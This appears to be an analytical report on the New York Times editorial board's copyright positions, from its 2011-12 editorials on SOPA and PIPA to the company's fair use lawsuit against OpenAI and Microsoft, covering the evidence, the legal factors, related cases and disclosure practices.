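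### Online piracy

The board wrote at least three editorials on online piracy in 2011 and early 2012. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, added all three to the Congressional Record in his Senate speech *The Internet* (Wyden, 2012). He had blocked one of the bills they discuss, the Protect IP Act.

On 8 June 2011 the board wrote that the Protect IP Act "should be fixed, not discarded", and praised the Senate Judiciary Committee for its efforts. The Senate bill was aimed at websites, mostly foreign, that offered pirated films, music and software or sold counterfeit goods. If nobody could find a site's operator, the government or a private party could ask a judge to make advertising networks and payment companies stop doing business with the site. The government, but not private parties, could also make internet providers redirect traffic away from the site and search engines stop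 linking to it.

The board approved of the bill's financial measures but not of blocking sites. Users could get around a block by typing in the site's numerical address, and security experts warned that redirecting traffic would mimic what hackers do when they take over a domain. The board also thought the bill defined wrongdoing too broadly. It recalled that a record label had once demanded that YouTube take down a home video of a toddler moving to a Prince song in a kitchen. It said private companies might overreach in the same way if they could go after any site that "facilitates" infringement.

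The House bill, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), gave copyright owners more power. An owner could have a website's payments and advertising cut off just by filing a notice that part of the site enabled infringement. The site would have five days to assert its innocence, and it could not sue a payment company that had wrongly dropped it. In its editorial of 26 November 2011, the board said this could stifle legitimate speech because a payment company that risks nothing by obeying a notice will usually obey it, whether or not the accusation is true.

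The board asked Congress to require a court order before anyone could cut off a site's money, and to aim the bill only at foreign sites. It also wanted those sites to have the same "safe harbor" that American ones have under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Under that law, a platform such as YouTube is not liable for pirated material it unknowingly hosts, as long as it removes the material when notified.

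Like the board's later privacy proposals, these demands would make the more powerful party justify itself in advance, so that the weaker party would no longer have to object afterwards. The board wanted copyright owners to get a court order before cutting off a website, and companies to get permission before collecting someone's data.

The copyright safe harbor is narrower than Section 230, so the board's support for one is weak evidence of its view of the other. A platform loses the safe harbor if it ignores a valid copyright notice, while Section 230 generally protects a platform even if it knowingly leaves up a user's defamatory post.

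The board opposed SOPA and PIPA (the Protect IP Act) as written and wanted Congress to pass narrower versions. It thought cutting off pirates' money was the right approach, a view the technology blog Techdirt admitted to having "some issues" with. Techdirt's *NY Times & LA Times Both Come Out Against SOPA & PIPA* (2011) was right that this was the newspaper's position and not a columnist's, but it overstated the board's opposition by announcing that the Times had "officially come out against" both bills.

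The board was less careful with statistics than with legal procedure. In June 2011 it wrote that piracy and counterfeiting cost industries "hundreds of billions of dollars". A year earlier, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had reported that it could not substantiate several widely quoted estimates of such losses. In January 2012 the board said that pirate sites received 53 billion visits a year, "more than Google or Wikipedia", but that is about 145 million a day, and Google was by then handling more than a billion searches a day. The board's objections to the bills don't depend on these numbers, though its urgency about piracy partly does.

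By the time the board published its third editorial, on 18 January 2012, several senators had withdrawn their support for the bills. Wikipedia had taken its English-language site offline for the day in protest, and Google had put a black bar on its homepage. The board was "happy" that the drive to pass the bills had slowed, but said Congress must keep working on the problem. It also said internet companies now had a responsibility to propose a workable alternative. Wyden and a few colleagues had already proposed one, the OPEN Act, which they said would target foreign pirate sites without threatening speech. Congress passed none of the three bills.

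## What does the company claim against OpenAI and Microsoft, and does the board share its case?

In its lawsuit, The New York Times Company accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of copying millions of its articles to build products that compete with its journalism. The defendants say the copying is fair use, a doctrine in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the case in Manhattan, has not yet ruled on that defence. The board wrote about copyright long before the lawsuit, but it has not argued the company's case in any of its known editorials on AI.

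### The complaint and how it changed

In its complaint of 27 December 2023, the company alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had copied its articles to train their models, that ChatGPT could reproduce some articles almost word for word, and that chatbot answers were reducing its readership and licence fees. Fortune (2023) reported that the company put the damages in the billions of dollars but did not demand a specific sum.

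In April 2025 Stein allowed the claims of direct infringement, contributory infringement (helping others to infringe) and trademark dilution to proceed. He dismissed claims of unfair competition and violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025). Some version of the DMCA claim was still in the case in September 2026, because OpenAI was then defending itself against the charge that it had removed bylines and copyright notices from articles.

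The contributory claims became harder to sustain after a Supreme Court ruling. In June 2026 the news organisations asked to drop some of them and rewrite others, according to Mealey's *News Plaintiffs Ask To Amend Contributory Copyright Claims Against Microsoft* (2026). Stein dismissed more claims in August, and the company filed its third amended complaint two weeks later. The case now depends more on copying by OpenAI and Microsoft themselves than on what users do with chatbots.

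The company has four fellow plaintiffs: Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept, and the publishers of the New York Daily News and its sister papers. On 4 September 2026, all sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, the publishers' 92-page brief seeks judgment on copying at five stages. The first four are acquiring articles, training on them, "grounding" (fetching web pages to answer a question) and producing outputs. The public version blacks out the fifth.

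The publishers also want damages for each article rather than each newspaper issue. The company is suing over about 6 million articles published between 1928 and 2024. If it proved that all of them were infringed, damages at the ordinary statutory minimum of $750 per work would total about $4.5 billion. Counting each daily issue from those years as one work would lower the minimum total to roughly $27 million.

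### The evidence about copying

OpenAI doesn't deny that news articles were in its training data. Its lawyers say in the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the company used a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public index of billions of web pages, and built further datasets from other sites. The publishers say OpenAI also obtained an archive of more than 1.8 million Times articles, from 1987 to 2007, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial linguistic education, research and technology development.

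The two sides disagree much more about the models' output. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 that reproduced the plaintiffs' text verbatim, or about one in 830,000. The plaintiffs' own experts found similar or lower rates. These rates suggest that people don't routinely use ChatGPT to read Times articles for free. But most of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with news, so the rates don't show how often ChatGPT reproduces an article's text when someone asks about that article. More than a billion people use OpenAI's models each week. If each had one conversation a week, about 1,200 of those conversations would reproduce the plaintiffs' text verbatim at the rate OpenAI's expert found.

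OpenAI also says the company manipulated prompts to produce the near-verbatim examples in its complaint. In March 2026, OpenAI asked to question the consultant who worked on them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

The publishers say OpenAI has hidden evidence. That same month Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). In July the publishers asked for sanctions. A lawyer for the Daily News accused OpenAI of "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026)). Because that motion was still pending in September, the publishers sought judgment on grounding and outputs against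 Microsoft alone. OpenAI, in turn, says the Times secretly deleted records of its own use of OpenAI's models.

Wang's March order also covered parts of the OpenAI president's journal. Much of what executives wrote privately is still blacked out in the September briefs. In one remark that became public, Microsoft's lead counsel said the advantage of chatbots is that they are "actually designed to answer your question" instead of supplying links (MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026)). This shows that Microsoft understood the appeal of an answer that saves a click. Microsoft also recorded that users clicked through to the plaintiffs' sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing searches, though the size of the drop is secret. These figures are better evidence of harm than the remark, but a reader who doesn't click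 in Copilot may still reach the Times another way.

### One article and the four fair use factors

Suppose the Times published a 2,000-word investigation of a nursing-home chain in 2019, and OpenAI copied it into its training data. Suppose also that in autumn 2023 a user asked ChatGPT whether the chain was safe, and the chatbot fetched the article from the Times website and replied with a 150-word summary and a link. OpenAI would have copied the article twice, once to train the model and once to answer the question, and a court could find only one of those copies fair.

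Fair use is a defence, so OpenAI has to prove it. Congress listed four factors for courts to weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

A use is "transformative" if it adds something new with a different purpose, and courts favour such uses. OpenAI says it used the Times's articles, which were written for human readers, to teach a model the patterns of language and facts about the world. The US Justice Department backed OpenAI in its *Statement of Interest of the United States*, dated 1 September 2026. The department compared training to the teenage Joan Didion typing out Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked. The comparison shows why learning from a text is different from republishing it, but Didion didn't copy millions of works or build a commercial service that answers questions for a billion people.

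The summary's purpose is much closer to the article's, since both tell a reader about nursing homes. Kint (2026), in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it*, notes that the publishers rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against the Andy Warhol Foundation. Warhol's portrait of Prince in that case served the same commercial purpose as the photograph he had worked from. OpenAI replies that its browsing tool extracts facts and never shows users the page it copied. The publishers have the better argument on the summary, though OpenAI has the better one on training. The Wikimedia Foundation, which supports neither side, similarly told the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

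**Nature of the work.** Copyright protects how a reporter writes a story but not the facts in it, and courts give published factual work less protection than fiction. This helps OpenAI with both copies. Its lawyers chose very easy examples, including sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. A long investigation has more protected expression than a television schedule, in both its structure and its sentences. The Justice Department expects this factor and the next to matter little.

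The amount copied looks bad for OpenAI, which used the whole article for training. But in 2015 the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, allowed Google to scan entire books for a search engine that displayed only snippets. The court cared most about how much text the public could see. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to extract articles from OpenAI's models. They got partial text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each of those works. For the nursing-home article, that would be under 90 words. In their October reply, the publishers said the technology companies envisage a world where they can freely copy entire articles (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*). That objection is stronger if the model can show readers the articles than if the copies stay inside OpenAI.

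**Market effect.** OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb, who studied individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the plaintiffs' sites. OpenAI also says that the Times has a record number of subscribers and that more than 95 percent of the Times articles at issue predate OpenAI's founding in 2015. Microsoft says there is "no evidence of market substitution" (MLex, *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims*, 2026).

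Kint, who runs a trade body for publishers including the Times, answers that growth across a whole company doesn't rule out harm from copying particular works. That is right, because the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. But according to OpenAI, the publishers' experts have not produced their own estimate of the traffic lost to ChatGPT. The burden of proof is on OpenAI, but such an estimate would strengthen the publishers' position.

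Even if the Times proves that it lost readers, the loss may not count. In the Google case, the Second Circuit held that copyright generally doesn't protect an author from losing a sale because a snippet supplied a fact the reader wanted. If the ChatGPT user wanted only the nursing homes' inspection results, the Times has no right to that visit. The claim would be much stronger if the summary closely followed the article's wording and structure. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the publishers want Stein to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit instead of recent trial courts in California. The Google ruling is one of the Second Circuit decisions he would have to follow.

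The publishers also argue that free copying deprives them of licence fees, since AI companies already pay for news. Existing deals make this plausible, but the reasoning is partly circular, because the Times is entitled to a fee only if the law requires permission. Their other argument is that cheap AI-generated articles will dilute the market. They estimate that generating a million 500-word articles would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each. The Justice Department rejects the dilution theory, saying that articles that copy no protected expression are ordinary competition. It also says that courts should weigh the public benefits of AI, and that licensing costs would leave training to the largest technology companies and subsidise "old mainstream media companies".

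The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the Copyright Office had taken a more cautious view of AI training before the Justice Department filed. Revera's *US DOJ Backs OpenAI in Copyright Case* reports that the Times accused the administration of siding with trillion-dollar AI companies against the creators whose work the companies had stolen.

OpenAI also has a fallback argument for the summary. In March 2023 it explained how websites could block its browsing tool by adding two lines to a file called robots.txt. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the paper waited nearly a year to block the tool. OpenAI says the delay amounted to permission. The delay shows that the Times knew how to refuse, but not that it agreed. OpenAI makes this argument only about browsing, so it would not justify the training copy.

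### Other courts and the wait for a ruling

Two federal judges in California found AI training to be fair use in June 2025, in cases that authors brought against Anthropic and Meta. But the judge in the Anthropic case refused to excuse the company's library of pirated books, and Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. The judge in the Meta case thought the authors had argued poorly and suggested that market dilution could defeat fair use in other cases. The publishers now rely on that suggestion. They also say they have shown that AI outputs compete with their work, which the authors never did.

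By contrast, a federal court in Delaware had already ruled against Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up sued by Thomson Reuters. It rejected Ross's fair use defence and found that the company had infringed 2,243 of the short case summaries in Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. The ruling was on appeal in December 2025 (LawNext, 2025). The case is only a partial guide to ChatGPT, because Ross had used the material to build a direct competitor and its product did not generate articles or conversation.

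Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside parties on 6 November 2026. Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, lists the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the filmmaker Ken Burns among the publishers' supporters, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Library Association among OpenAI's. Stein had not ruled on fair use when Hendrix wrote on 11 November, and there has been no sign of a ruling since. If Stein finds that the important facts are in dispute, the case could go to trial in 2027.

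### The publisher's speech and the company's own AI business

A. G. Sulzberger made the case outside court in June 2026 in *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, a speech to news executives in Marseille. He accused AI companies of "a brazen theft of intellectual property". He wants them to get permission to use journalism and to pay for it, as they pay for engineers, chips and electricity.

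He suggested that publishers ask lawmakers to:

- reinforce copyright protections for the AI era
- make bots identify themselves and limit their ability to strip websites without permission
- require AI companies to disclose when and how they use news
- hold AI companies legally responsible for defamatory content that their systems generate

The last demand goes well beyond the lawsuit. Sulzberger also overstated his legal position when he said AI companies were violating "settled law". The law on AI training was not settled in June 2026, and two judges had already ruled for the developers on that question.

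Sulzberger said the company had spent more than $20 million on litigation in two and a half years. It has also sued Perplexity, an AI search company that he accused of openly defying websites' objections to scraping. The company has, however, licensed its articles to Amazon for use in AI products. Amazon pays at least $20 million a year, according to halloftechnologie's blog post *Microsoft tries to keep its consumer Copilot out of New York Times* (2025). One year of that fee would roughly cover the legal costs he described, but it is about 1 percent of the more than $2 billion he said the Times spent on its journalism in 2025.

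Sulzberger said his colleagues at the Times also use AI to report, edit, distribute and make money from their journalism, with humans making the decisions. One internal tool, ChatExplorer, runs on OpenAI's models. OpenAI and Microsoft fought to obtain more than 80,000 of its logs, arguing that these would show people using the models without infringing copyright (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Push for Records on Times' Use of ChatGPT Tool* (2025)). Wang had earlier refused to order the Times to hand over material about its use of AI tools because she saw fair use as a question about the defendant's copying, according to SDNY Blog, which covers the Manhattan court. OpenAI can reasonably cite the newsroom's use as evidence that its models are valuable, but the Times can use them without accepting how OpenAI obtained the materials.

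### Disclosure and the board

Times news reports about OpenAI mention the lawsuit and say that OpenAI denies the claims. OpenAI complains on its website, in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, that these disclosures are too prominent and often come in the middle of a story. This complaint is weak, since that may be where readers need the information. Its more serious complaint is that the Times "barely" covered the two California rulings in June 2025. If that is true, the newsroom served its readers badly on a subject in which its owner has a stake.

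OpenAI's criticism there is about the Times Company and its news coverage, not its editorials. The note under the board's byline doesn't mention the company's lawsuits. WTOP's excerpt of the July 2026 chip editorial has no disclosure either, though the original may have one.

Disclosing the lawsuit was less necessary in the editorial than in a report on OpenAI, because the editorial discussed Nvidia, Moonshot and Anthropic, none of which the company has sued. Still, a ruling on fair use could change what every American AI developer pays for training data, and the board could easily have added a sentence about the lawsuit.

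The same editorial is some evidence that the board doesn't simply follow the publisher. Sulzberger criticised Anthropic in June for being unwilling to pay for the journalism it uses, but in July the board still drew on Anthropic's release of Mythos and its chief executive's views to argue for export controls.

The board's wider argument about China is even less convenient for the company. The Justice Department supports OpenAI partly because it thinks copyright obstacles would help foreign adversaries overtake the United States in AI. Sulzberger answers that America weakens itself when it abandons intellectual property protections. An editorial on competition with China would have been a natural place to make that point if the board had wanted to help the lawsuit.

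The board may have written about AI and copyright in an editorial that the syndicated roundups did not include. Any such editorial should disclose the lawsuit prominently. Bridgewater's executives disclosed their firm's stake in their guest essay, and the board has at least as direct an interest because its employer is the plaintiff.
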